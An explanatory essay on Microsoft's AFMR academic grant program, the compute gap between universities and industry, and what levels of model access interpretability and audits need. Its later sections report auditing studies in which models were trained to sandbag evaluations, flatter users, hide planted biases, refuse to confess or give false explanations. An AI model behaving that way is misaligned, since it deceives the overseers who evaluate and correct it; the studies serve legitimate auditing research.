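# Microsoft's AFMR Program and the Debate over Academic Access to Frontier AI Models

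## What AFMR gave researchers and how it ended

Accelerating Foundation Models Research (AFMR) was a Microsoft Research grant program. Starting in April 2023, it gave university researchers an allowance to spend on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and access to AI models that ran there, including OpenAI's. Microsoft has since closed the program. AFMR was one response to a continuing problem. Companies build the most capable AI models on equipment that few universities can afford, and academics who want to study or use those models need someone to give them access. People disagree about whether grants from the companies themselves are a good way to provide it.

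A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. A trained model consists of its *weights*, often many billions of numbers learned during training. The first and most expensive stage of training is *pre-training*, on a very large dataset. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of hospital reports, and costs far less. Both require *compute*, or processing power, usually from specialised chips called GPUs. Even running a large model takes a lot of compute.

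Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough compute can download such an *open-weight* model, run it and examine its internals. Others keep the weights private and offer an *API*, an interface for sending inputs to a model on the provider's machines and receiving its outputs. A researcher with *API-only access* sees the inputs and outputs, but neither the weights nor the values the model computes in between. Providers charge for computing and API use, by the hour or by the amount of text, and *cloud credits* are a prepaid allowance against those charges. Credits can be spent only with the provider that issued them, so Azure credits can't be used at Google or Amazon, and they can't be used to pay a doctoral student.

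### From the Turing program to AFMR

Microsoft had tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its Turing Academic Program let selected university teams work with the company's own Turing family of language models, and Microsoft wrote that participants had been doing so for two years by the time of a 2022 workshop. Microsoft said in October 2022 that it offered access because building and experimenting with the largest models took data and computing resources often beyond the reach of university teams. Such models could also produce offensive and biased text, and Microsoft wanted to understand that behaviour better and find ways to limit the harm. It described the projects as collaborations to "stress test" the models, and the first-round entry for a team from the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses lists Microsoft staff among the members.

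That arrangement did not grow. Evelyne Viegas, the Microsoft Research director who became the public voice of AFMR, explains in the Microsoft Research podcast *Ideas* (Huizinga, Viegas and colleagues) that serving many teams required a standard procedure and a platform such as Azure, with security and privacy built in. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Accelerate Foundation Models Research*, the Microsoft blog post that introduced the new program, Viegas recalls being excited at first, then worried that researchers outside industry would have no access to the technology, which could hold up academic work. Microsoft was by then offering OpenAI's models to customers through Azure, so it had both the models and a way to distribute them.

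AFMR began with a pilot for a small number of participants. Microsoft's *AI 'for all'*, a feature article from March 2024, dates the launch to April 2023. Researchers at Stanford used the pilot to adapt language models to summarise radiology reports. A Harvard group built a chat application on GPT-4 for asking questions about the astronomy literature, and a team at North Carolina A&T State University worked on monitoring traffic from drone footage. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) set up a writing tutor, described below.

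Microsoft gave AFMR three goals: aligning AI with shared human goals, values and preferences; improving the ways people interact with AI; and speeding up discovery in the natural sciences. Almost any project that uses a language model could fit these goals, and Microsoft accepted a wide range, from benchmarks and auditing to music and law. Microsoft's slide deck *Accelerate Foundation Models Research Program* (2024) lists both "Democratize access to research resources" and "Advocacy and policy" as focus areas.

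Viegas has also tied the program to the voluntary commitments on trustworthy and secure AI that the Biden administration drafted and Microsoft and other companies signed. The White House announced those commitments in July 2023, three months after the program launched, so they cannot have been the original reason for it, but they may well have influenced its expansion. The program's public page, Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* (2023), dates from the same month, and the first open call followed in August.

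### The fall 2023 call

In *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023), Microsoft invited proposals from anywhere in the world on 24 August, with a deadline 19 days later, on 12 September. It promised decisions by 22 September. Successful researchers could receive up to $20,000 in Azure credits, to be used by 31 January 2024.

Researchers therefore had a little over four months to use the money. That is enough time to run a benchmark through an API, but it is tight for a study with human participants, which needs approval from an ethics board before it can begin.

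The models came with different permissions:

| What the call offered | What a researcher could do with it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompting only |
| GPT-3 series | Prompting and fine-tuning |
| Codex | Understand and generate program code |
| DALL-E 2 | Create images from a text description |
| Embedding models | Turn text into numbers for search and comparison |
| Open models, including Meta's Llama 2 family | Run, fine-tune and inspect, since the weights are public |

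Researchers could also use Azure's services for speech, vision and translation. "Prompting only" means that researchers could only send GPT-4 text and read its reply. Fine-tuning GPT-3 also let them change how the model behaved, but did not give them its weights.

The models AFMR offered included Llama 2, whose weights were public. Viegas says in the podcast that the grants covered compute as well as API access, so a grantee could in principle run Llama 2 on Azure, read its internal values and alter them. AFMR was therefore not strictly API-only, although people often describe company grants that way. Microsoft later added Phi, a family of small models from its own researchers. The models whose internals grantees could study were weaker than GPT-4, which they could not inspect.

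The standard award was in kind and included no salary money, though a later call for minority-serving institutions in the United States made allowance for students' time. Grantees could also attend conferences and online events and work with Microsoft's scientists. Viegas emphasizes this contact, saying that seeing what others are doing speeds up a researcher's own work.

### How large it was

Every figure for the size of AFMR is Microsoft's own, and the figures measure different things. The fall 2023 call drew close to 400 proposals from 170 universities in 33 countries, according to the Microsoft blog post. In March 2024 Microsoft said it had awarded grants to 200 projects in 15 countries. A year later, in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company counted over 300 published papers and over 123 institutions in 19 countries. Its annual report for 2024, as quoted in Microsoft's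 *News & features*, gives only "hundreds of projects".

The 200 projects include pilot work, such as KAIST's, that did not come through the fall call, so dividing 200 by the 400 applicants does not give the success rate. The count of papers is harder still to interpret, because Microsoft credits them to the AFMR "research community", which includes papers for which the grant paid every computing bill and papers for which it paid only a few. Some of the 300 would have appeared without the program. Estimating how many would require comparing grantees with similar teams that did not receive grants.

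In December 2025, Microsoft's list of collaborators had about 120 entries, well over half of them in the United States. India, Canada, Britain and East Asia were also well represented. The University of Pretoria was the only African institution, and the list included no Latin American institutions.

### Two projects

Most courses at KAIST are in English, but most students are not native speakers. Alice Oh, a computer scientist there, and her colleagues wanted to see how students would use a chatbot to revise their essays over a semester. Their study, *RECIPE4U* (Han, Yoo and colleagues, 2024), followed 212 students (Microsoft's figure is 213) in three English writing courses. Each student worked on an essay beside a chat window, where a model instructed to act as a writing teacher answered questions. The platform recorded the messages and every change to the essay, and students rated the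 replies from 1 to 5.

Students liked the chatbot, giving it an average rating of 4.13, and most often asked for help with language issues such as grammar and vocabulary. Their average essay score rose from 10.08 out of 15 on the first essay to 11.17 on the final one. But they were also taking a writing course, and the study had no comparison group that took the course without the chatbot, so the rise cannot be attributed to the chatbot alone. In the logs, students treated the chatbot as a clever classmate, sometimes checking their professor's marking against it. They also ignored it when it corrected things they had not asked about or objected to a word that was not in the essay.

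Microsoft's account of the project differs from the paper on two important points. Microsoft says the chatbot ran on GPT-4 and would answer questions but not write essays. Han and colleagues say it ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model. They also found that the safeguard worked only some of the time. One student asked the chatbot to write a paragraph and pasted it in unchanged, and in 22 instances students relied on it for answers to quizzes and assignments.

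The study did use GPT-4 to analyse the logs. The team tested whether software could predict if a student had found a reply helpful. GPT-4 scored at most 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller open model, fine-tuned on a machine with four consumer graphics cards, scored 0.91. For this task, access to the frontier model was useful mainly for comparison. The paper acknowledges AFMR for models and credits, alongside support from the company Elice and the Korean government.

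The Oxford project was larger and had less to do with Microsoft than the company's account suggests. Developers tune language models on human feedback by having people rate answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. The raters have often been small, unrepresentative groups. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much this matters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, asked them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a model, and then had them hold 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. A participant typed an opening message, saw up to four anonymous replies, scored each one, and continued the conversation with the highest-scoring reply. The researchers steered some conversations towards values and controversial topics, where they expected people to disagree.

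The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the subject. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, while a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places in Africa. Even with samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten changed from one draw to the next. When Kirk and colleagues simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody, a choice by men alone tended to leave other people worse off. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others.

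This is a substantial result, though the researchers note that all participants spoke English and that the sample still leaned white, Western and educated. Microsoft presents the study as an AFMR project, but the acknowledgements credit eight companies. The main award came from Meta, and AFMR supplied "additional compute support". OpenAI, Anthropic, Aleph Alpha, Google, Hugging Face and Cohere gave access or credits, while the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation helped with annotation. The study needed access to rival companies' models to compare them, and in 2023 Azure credits did not cover Anthropic's Claude 2 or Google's PaLM 2.

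### The close and what followed

By September 2026, Microsoft's program page, *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, carried a notice that AFMR "has reached its conclusion" and that the company keeps the pages for reference. The notice is undated and gives no reason. The version Microsoft last edited on 15 December 2025 had no such notice, though it already directed readers to a successor. The Turing program ended with a notice in almost the same words.

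AFMR's successor is the Agentic AI Research and Innovation initiative (AARI), described on a Microsoft page dated 4 December 2025 (*Agentic AI Research and Innovation*, 2025). It focuses on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, and has goals in applications, basic understanding and safety. Microsoft calls it "a natural evolution" of AFMR, which is fair as a description of its subject matter, but it gives academics access in a different way. Microsoft lists 12 projects, including work on robots at the University of Washington, supply chains at MIT and the risks of agents working together at Stanford. Each pairs one university researcher with one Microsoft researcher, and ten of the 12 universities were already on AFMR's list of collaborators. AFMR had 200 projects at its March 2024 count and took proposals from anyone at a university. AARI is closer in form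 to the old Turing program, in which a few chosen teams worked alongside company staff.

In July 2026 Microsoft added a different kind of program, the External Red Team Alliance. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before someone else does. Microsoft's AI red team announced unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents for research on AI safety and security in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The team is also building a network of outside specialists in particular languages, regions or types of attack to take part in the testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026) reported the alliance at the end of a long list of security products Microsoft launched that month.

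The gifts are small but unrestricted. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, puts the University of Washington's at $25,000, slightly more than the maximum AFMR credit award in 2023. Tseng had come to the university that spring from a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research. Her lab can spend the money on a student's time or on a rival company's models, which Azure credits did not allow.

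## The view that company grants narrow the gap with industry

Supporters of programs like AFMR point out that a few companies own most of the computing capacity that large models need. Viegas said in Microsoft's March 2024 feature that AI development had created "a need for industry to open up capacity for academia". Academics often have to wait for shared university machines, which may be too weak to run a large model. A company already running the models can give academics access quickly.

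Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, bases his case for the grants on the value of university research to science, culture and society. In a statement on Microsoft Research's *AFMR Creativity and Design* page, he says the grants help academics get "access to the latest and leading AI models". According to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, the proposals in Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a blueprint for policymakers with a foreword by Smith, included academic and nonprofit access to AI resources and more computing for research.

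The second argument for this view is that outsiders ask questions a company would miss. When Microsoft introduced AFMR, it singled out researchers working outside computer science. Viegas says in the podcast by Huizinga and colleagues that Microsoft could not just "drink our own Kool-Aid" on safety and needed outsiders.

Two grantees on the same podcast give examples. Muhammed Idris, of the Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta, became worried about language models after learning that GPT-3, when asked to finish a joke about two Muslims walking into a bar, wrote a violent ending about two thirds of the time. Idris's team tests how well models explain breast and cervical cancer screening to the women least likely to be screened. General-purpose models wrote text that was easier to understand, while models tuned on medical text were safer and more accurate. Cesar Torres runs a workshop for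 crafts such as ceramics and glass at the University of Texas at Arlington, and studies whether a model can suggest unexpected uses for familiar tools. Torres says that people working with the model did better than people or the model alone. Microsoft chose both guests, so they are not a fair sample of grantees, but a product team probably would not have started either project.

### How wide the gap is

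In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) coined the term *compute divide* for the divide between large firms and non-elite universities. They examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their presence since 2012, when deep learning, the method behind today's models, took off. Among universities, the increase was concentrated in the top 50, so a grant program that mostly reaches famous universities would miss the researchers with the least computing power.

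*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers were making about 81%. At NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference, teams with company members reported hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams.

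Industry's lead is even larger in the newest count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry and one to academia. Most of the others were collaborations between the two. Industry leads in both counts, but they aren't directly comparable because the 95 include models of every size and the research group Epoch AI picks them by hand.

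The best source on the computing resources academics have is a small survey by Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024). *$100K or 100 Days* surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and those with better access could keep them for weeks. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower, and some complained of waiting two or three days for access. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was expecting a national system with 10,000 of the newest chips. The survey recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, which may have attracted people who were unhappy with their access to compute.

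The gap also seems to be growing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing clusters at leading American universities grow by about 18% a year and industry's by about 78%. If both rates held for five years, industry's lead would multiply almost eightfold. The survey excludes temporary cloud credits, so its university figures would not include a grant like AFMR's.

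Academics write most of the research on foundation models. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 4,851 had an academic as senior author and 1,425 had a company researcher. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. The median may be too low. Only about one paper in six stated its GPU count, and in 46% of the 140 papers the team could check with the authors, the real number was higher than the published one.

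Academics manage this because most of them work on models that someone else has trained. Nearly half the papers dealt with running models and 36% with adapting them after pre-training. Only 13% concerned pre-training, and those used significantly more GPUs. Researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most, followed by closed models such as GPT. Besiroglu and colleagues had seen the same pattern with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. This helps the case for company grants, since academics can do a great deal with access to an existing model.

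Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between citations and the number of GPUs, and a stronger one between citations and total processing power. Well-equipped labs also tend to have famous names and more staff, so these correlations don't show how many citations an extra machine would bring.

### Is compute what researchers lack?

The main challenge to this view comes from a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked American AI researchers what held their work back. They received 410 complete responses, about two thirds of them from academics, and 123 partial ones.

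Of the respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. With twice the budget, about half would have hired people first, and about a fifth would have bought compute. Respondents also abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. Academics and company researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours on their most compute-intensive project. This conflicts less than it seems to with Besiroglu and colleagues' fivefold difference, because an hour on a cheap GPU counts the same as an hour on an expensive one.

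Heavy users of compute were the exception. They worried most about not having enough, especially the academics among them. CSET concluded that the people best placed to take up donated compute are those who already use a lot, so a well-meant program could widen inequalities between researchers.

Gelles and colleagues ran the main survey in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. They wrote that the compute problems of foundation models affected "a small minority of AI researchers". That minority has since grown quickly. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers at the eight conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024.

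Later evidence only partly supports the survey. The median of four GPUs supports the idea that much good work needs little hardware. The complaints that Khandelwal and colleagues collected in 2024 suggest otherwise, but the researchers asked only about compute, so their results don't show whether it now outranks talent. None of this later work repeated the comparison. Compute probably matters to more researchers than it did in 2022, but there is no good reason to think they have stopped needing people and data.

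### What $20,000 buys

Khandelwal and colleagues price a five-year reservation of eight A100s, a widely used data-centre GPU, at about $650,000 on Amazon's cloud. That comes to about $15 an hour, or $356 a day. At that rate, AFMR's top credit award of $20,000 would rent the eight GPUs for 56 days. This estimate uses Amazon's price, not Azure's, and may be generous because short rentals usually cost more per hour than a five-year commitment.

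The team also measured how long the same eight GPUs would take to train Pythia, a family of open models built for research. The costs below are those times multiplied by the daily rate.

| Pythia model | Days on eight A100s | Cost at the yardstick rate | Full runs from $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights | 6 | $2,100 | 9 |
| 1 billion | 9 | $3,200 | 6 |
| 2.8 billion | 35 | $12,500 | 1 |
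| 6.9 billion | 77 | $27,400 | 0 |

So the largest award would be enough to train the 1-billion-parameter model six times, but not enough to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model once. These training times assume careful tuning. With standard settings, the 1-billion-parameter model took more than twice as long on four GPUs.

Cash would have gone further for this purpose. At Khandelwal and colleagues' prices, $20,000 buys a desktop computer with a single A100. It would take 72 days to train the 1-billion-parameter model, but the lab would keep the computer and could complete about 25 runs over five years, leaving aside electricity and repairs. Credits are better for work concentrated in a few months, or for research using GPT-4, which a desktop with one A100 cannot run.

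The program was small by Microsoft's standards. If all 200 projects that Microsoft counted in March 2024 had received the maximum of $20,000, the credits would have totaled $4 million. Microsoft's capital spending runs to tens of billions of dollars a year, and even at $20 billion a year, the company would spend $4 million in under two hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because capital spending goes mainly on assets from which Microsoft expects to earn money, but it shows roughly how little of the company's capacity AFMR opened up.

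Microsoft could evidently have afforded a much larger AFMR, since it has given more elsewhere. In *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), it pledged $20 million in Azure credits, five times AFMR's ceiling, to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program that shares computing with researchers. In February 2026 it expanded a partnership with one university near its headquarters, the University of Washington. The university's *UW and Microsoft expand relationship to enhance AI learning and research* (2026) lists donated Azure credits and ten more places a year for graduate students to do research at Microsoft. Smith spoke of "many millions of dollars of additional compute", some donated and some discounted, according to GeekWire's *As AI reshapes work, Microsoft and UW expand partnership*.

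### Who the first call missed

Viegas says that AFMR's first open call at first had "really no participation" from minority-serving institutions, a group of American colleges and universities that includes historically black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions. The earlier pilot had included one, North Carolina A&T. Viegas describes the open call as a little naive because Microsoft had concentrated on the technology, while many people had not heard of the program or did not think they could apply.

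Microsoft responded with a separate call, due on 30 November 2023. According to Microsoft's *Innovation + Society* (2024), applicants could submit a two-page proposal for the usual $20,000 in credits plus $50,000 in unrestricted money. The research would run from January to June 2024, and grantees would then present their work at Microsoft's headquarters. Microsoft Research's *Announcing recipients of the AFMR Minority Serving Institutions grant* lists ten recipients at eight institutions. Besides Idris and Torres, they include a researcher at Alabama A&M University working on disaster recovery and environmental justice, and one at San Diego State University generating synthetic medical data.

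Credits alone would not have been enough because they cover computing but not people's time. Viegas explains that professors at some of these institutions teach far more than their colleagues elsewhere, and that Microsoft wanted their students to be able to spend time on the projects. Setting up Azure for a class also took time and effort, Torres found, but it proved worthwhile when students began to share what they had learned with others.

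In this call Microsoft offered two and a half times as much cash as compute. That fits what researchers had told Gelles and colleagues. The researchers gave people priority over machines and, when asked what the government should provide, chose grant funding more often than computing. The call is some of the best evidence that a company can correct a program when it listens to the people the program missed. It also shows that offering free access to a model is not enough to reach everyone.

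### Using, studying and training

"The gap with industry" can mean that academics lack the means to use leading models, to study how they work, or to train them. AFMR did not affect these three gaps equally.

AFMR could narrow the gap in using models more than any other gap. Companies released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, according to Stanford HAI, and anyone who can pay can usually use such a model. A modest grant can therefore decide whether a researcher with no cloud budget can carry out a project. An astronomer or a cancer researcher may never need more than this kind of access. Companies can also provide it to very large numbers of people. In 2026 OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 academics, as R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reported. But credits run out, and a researcher who had no budget before the grant could easily have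 had none after it.

AFMR did very little to narrow the gap in training. Besiroglu and colleagues put the cost of training widely used models at more than $10 million even then, at least 500 times AFMR's largest credit award. Large training runs also need engineers who can keep big clusters of chips working together, and most doctoral students work alone or in small teams. For the NAIRR pilot, Microsoft offered selected projects A100s joined by fast connections, which is closer to what training requires.

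Still, academics don't have to match a frontier model to learn something from training. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that links images with text. Researchers at first attributed its success to the way it learned to match the two, but controlled experiments three years later showed that this method mattered less than they had thought. Researchers might have found the mistake sooner if more academics had been able to train models of moderate size, and an AFMR award could cover a few small experiments of this kind.

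AFMR's effect on the gap in studying models depended on the model. Grantees could examine the weights of open models such as Llama 2 but not those of GPT-4, and a larger grant would have let them run more prompts without changing that.

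## The view that an API is not enough to study how models work

Two papers make the case for giving researchers more than API access. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access researchers need. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that outsiders cannot test a model thoroughly only by querying it. The second paper is about audits, which are structured searches for risks in a system, but academics use the same methods in ordinary research.

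Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings), none relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine used open models and two combined sources. Across all 66 papers, only one of the 18 academic papers used an in-house model, compared with 26 of the 37 company papers. The sample leans towards industry because the search began with papers from five AI companies and research groups.

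Seven interviewees, all academics, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. Eight interviewees complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. One researcher had published a paper attributing a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, and later learned that the model had received no such training.

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. What testers find also depends on which prompts they think of. Testers can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it, and the model's explanation of its answer may not match what it computed. With access to the internals, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, check which concepts a model represents, and fine-tune it to see whether suppressed abilities return.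 Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

### What each level of access allows

Sampled outputs are enough to compare how models behave, as Kirk and colleagues did, but they don't show how close a model came to giving a different answer. Researchers with only sampled outputs therefore can't use ordinary constrained decoding, which forces a model to follow a format by excluding unsuitable words before it chooses one. An AFMR team at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, published a workaround for models "without Logit Access", meaning without access to the scores the model gives each possible next word.

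A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and picking one. Researchers who can see these probabilities can use constrained decoding, as an AFMR group at Georgia Tech did to transfer labels from one language to another. But the probabilities don't show how a model would respond to more training. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees could not do a project on that question without a practical way to fine-tune a model.

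A New York University project, also under AFMR, used fine-tuning to study whether repeated personalisation wears away a model's safety training. But researchers who fine-tune a model through an API can't see what changed inside it, so they can't run an experiment by Minder and colleagues that *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes. Minder's team compared a model's activations (the values it computes while processing text) before and after fine-tuning, and used the difference to work out what the training had been about.

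Researchers can do most interpretability work with a model's activations and gradients. Gradients measure how much the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. A provider could supply both without releasing the model. That access would still not be enough for SmoothQuant, an AFMR project at MIT, which rewrites a model's weights so that the model can compute with numbers that use fewer bits, halving its memory use.

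With access to a model's full weights, researchers can use SmoothQuant and any other method that permanently changes the model. But the weights don't show what data the model was trained on. Without knowing that, a researcher who finds a worrying behaviour can't tell whether the model copied it from the training data or produced it by generalising, a problem one interviewee raised with Bucknall and Trager.

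Training data can help answer that. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful text and child-abuse material nobody had noticed. But data alone cannot show how the finished model behaves, so Kirk and colleagues could not have obtained their rankings from it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a model as the minimum for an informative audit, because querying gives evidence about that particular system.

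### Why interpretability needs activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, but an API user sees only the output text.

*Probing* tests whether those numbers contain a given piece of information. A researcher runs the model on, say, thousands of true and false statements, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell from them which statements are true. If the classifier also works on new statements, the layer distinguishes true from false. Casper and colleagues suggest using probes to check whether a model flatters users by pandering to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of neutral replies. A successful probe shows only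 that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it.

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one part of the activations with the saved version. If the model now answers "Paris", that part carried the location. An API accepts only text, so researchers can't use it to insert the saved activations.

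A *sparse autoencoder* deals with the fact that one number in a model usually takes part in representing many concepts. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites a list of activations *a* as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction representing a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is active and try to name it. The autoencoder learns from a very large collection of activations, and text replies from an API cannot substitute for them.

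### Do audits work better with internal access?

Since 2025 several teams have tested this by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and seeing which tools uncover it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran over *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. One team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two of which sandbagged. The other team had 160 person-hours to find them with prompts, transcripts and probes. It judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that did not sandbag. The probes did better than prompting, but they gave false alarms on harmless habits that the first team had planted, such as double negatives.

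The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Fine-tuning was therefore the most useful tool, and a provider can offer it without exposing activations. The contest's success rates are not reliable because it had only one team of auditors and so few models.

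AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Adding the most effective tool, in which another model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. That tool doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it does need raw text completion, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

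The tools with internal access raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession. In one case, a sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one of 16 runs to eight, but two of the tools without internal access detected it in 15.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) suspected that such comparisons depend on how honestly a model explains itself. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some learned to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra information, and then predicted others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

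| The model's explanations | Ten decisions only | Plus the model's explanation | Plus a gradient method | Plus a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 72.0 |
| None | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
| False | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

When the model's explanations are truthful, asking it is the best method. When they aren't, internal access helps, but only by a few points and only with gradient-based methods. The advantage grew to about ten points when the agent saw three decisions instead of ten. Zhong and colleagues also prove that an internal tool can improve predictions only if it provides information that the decisions and explanation lack. Many current tools mostly reflect the input's content rather than how the model uses it.

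Other 2026 results are just as mixed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical tasks. All three internal tools helped auditors find racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra audit models that predict how stroke patients fare. Using only queries, it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. For two neural networks, also giving it the weights barely improved its description of them. But these models take 25 clinical measurements as input, so an auditor can cover their possible inputs far more thoroughly than a chatbot's.

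On this evidence, Casper and colleagues are right that internal access allows more kinds of test, but it does not yet make audits reliably better. However, the experiments test whether auditors can find a behaviour, and interpretability researchers also want to know what produces it. A team could find all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours by chatting and still not know how the model produces any of them.

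### What the programs offered

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is the clearest case of API-only support. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program*, applicants can get up to $1,000 in API credits, a twentieth of AFMR's maximum. The credits last 12 months, work only with publicly available models, and support research on responsible deployment, risks and effects on society. OpenAI reopened applications in February 2025 after revising the program and reviews them every three months. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, researchers at academic and other research organisations can apply, as can nonprofits that do research. Anyone who needs more credits must apply again.

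OpenAI lists interpretability among its interests, including how models work "mechanistically" and what concepts they use. Researchers can use the credits to run closed models, but not to see those models' activations. The credits can still help indirectly. For example, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to interpret the readings they took from an open model.

OpenAI's 2026 offer, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, provides model access, training and hands-on support to people who use AI in their scientific work. According to R&D World, it is part of a $250 million commitment to outside research through 2027. The program may help a geneticist a great deal, but it does not let researchers who study the model itself see any more of its internals.

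Google has taken almost the opposite approach, lending chips but no model. Stone (2017) announced the program in *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*, offering 1,000 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, to people outside universities as well as academics. Now called the *TPU Research Cloud*, the program still offers free use of a cluster of more than 1,000 TPU devices. Participants must publish their results or code and send Google feedback. The loan is temporary, and users pay for storage and the ordinary computers that drive the chips, which Google says generally cost little.

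Researchers who train a model on borrowed chips have its weights, its activations and a record of its training data. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the volunteer group EleutherAI released in 2021, came out of this program. A year later, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used it to study where language models store facts. They altered activations to locate a fact, then edited the weights to change it. GPT-J was much weaker than the leading closed models, but no API at the time would have allowed the experiment.

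Microsoft named interpretability as one aim of AFMR's work on "model advancement". The project list in Microsoft Research's *AFMR* (2024) has about 40 entries, and only a few clearly required access to model internals. Two of these, SmoothQuant and a project at Berkeley, aimed to make models more efficient to run, not to explain them. SmoothQuant used open model families such as OPT, BLOOM and LLaMA. A Michigan team wanted to understand how models combine several documents, but planned to use "prompt-based probing", which means asking the model to explain its reasoning. Casper and colleagues warn against relying on such explanations.

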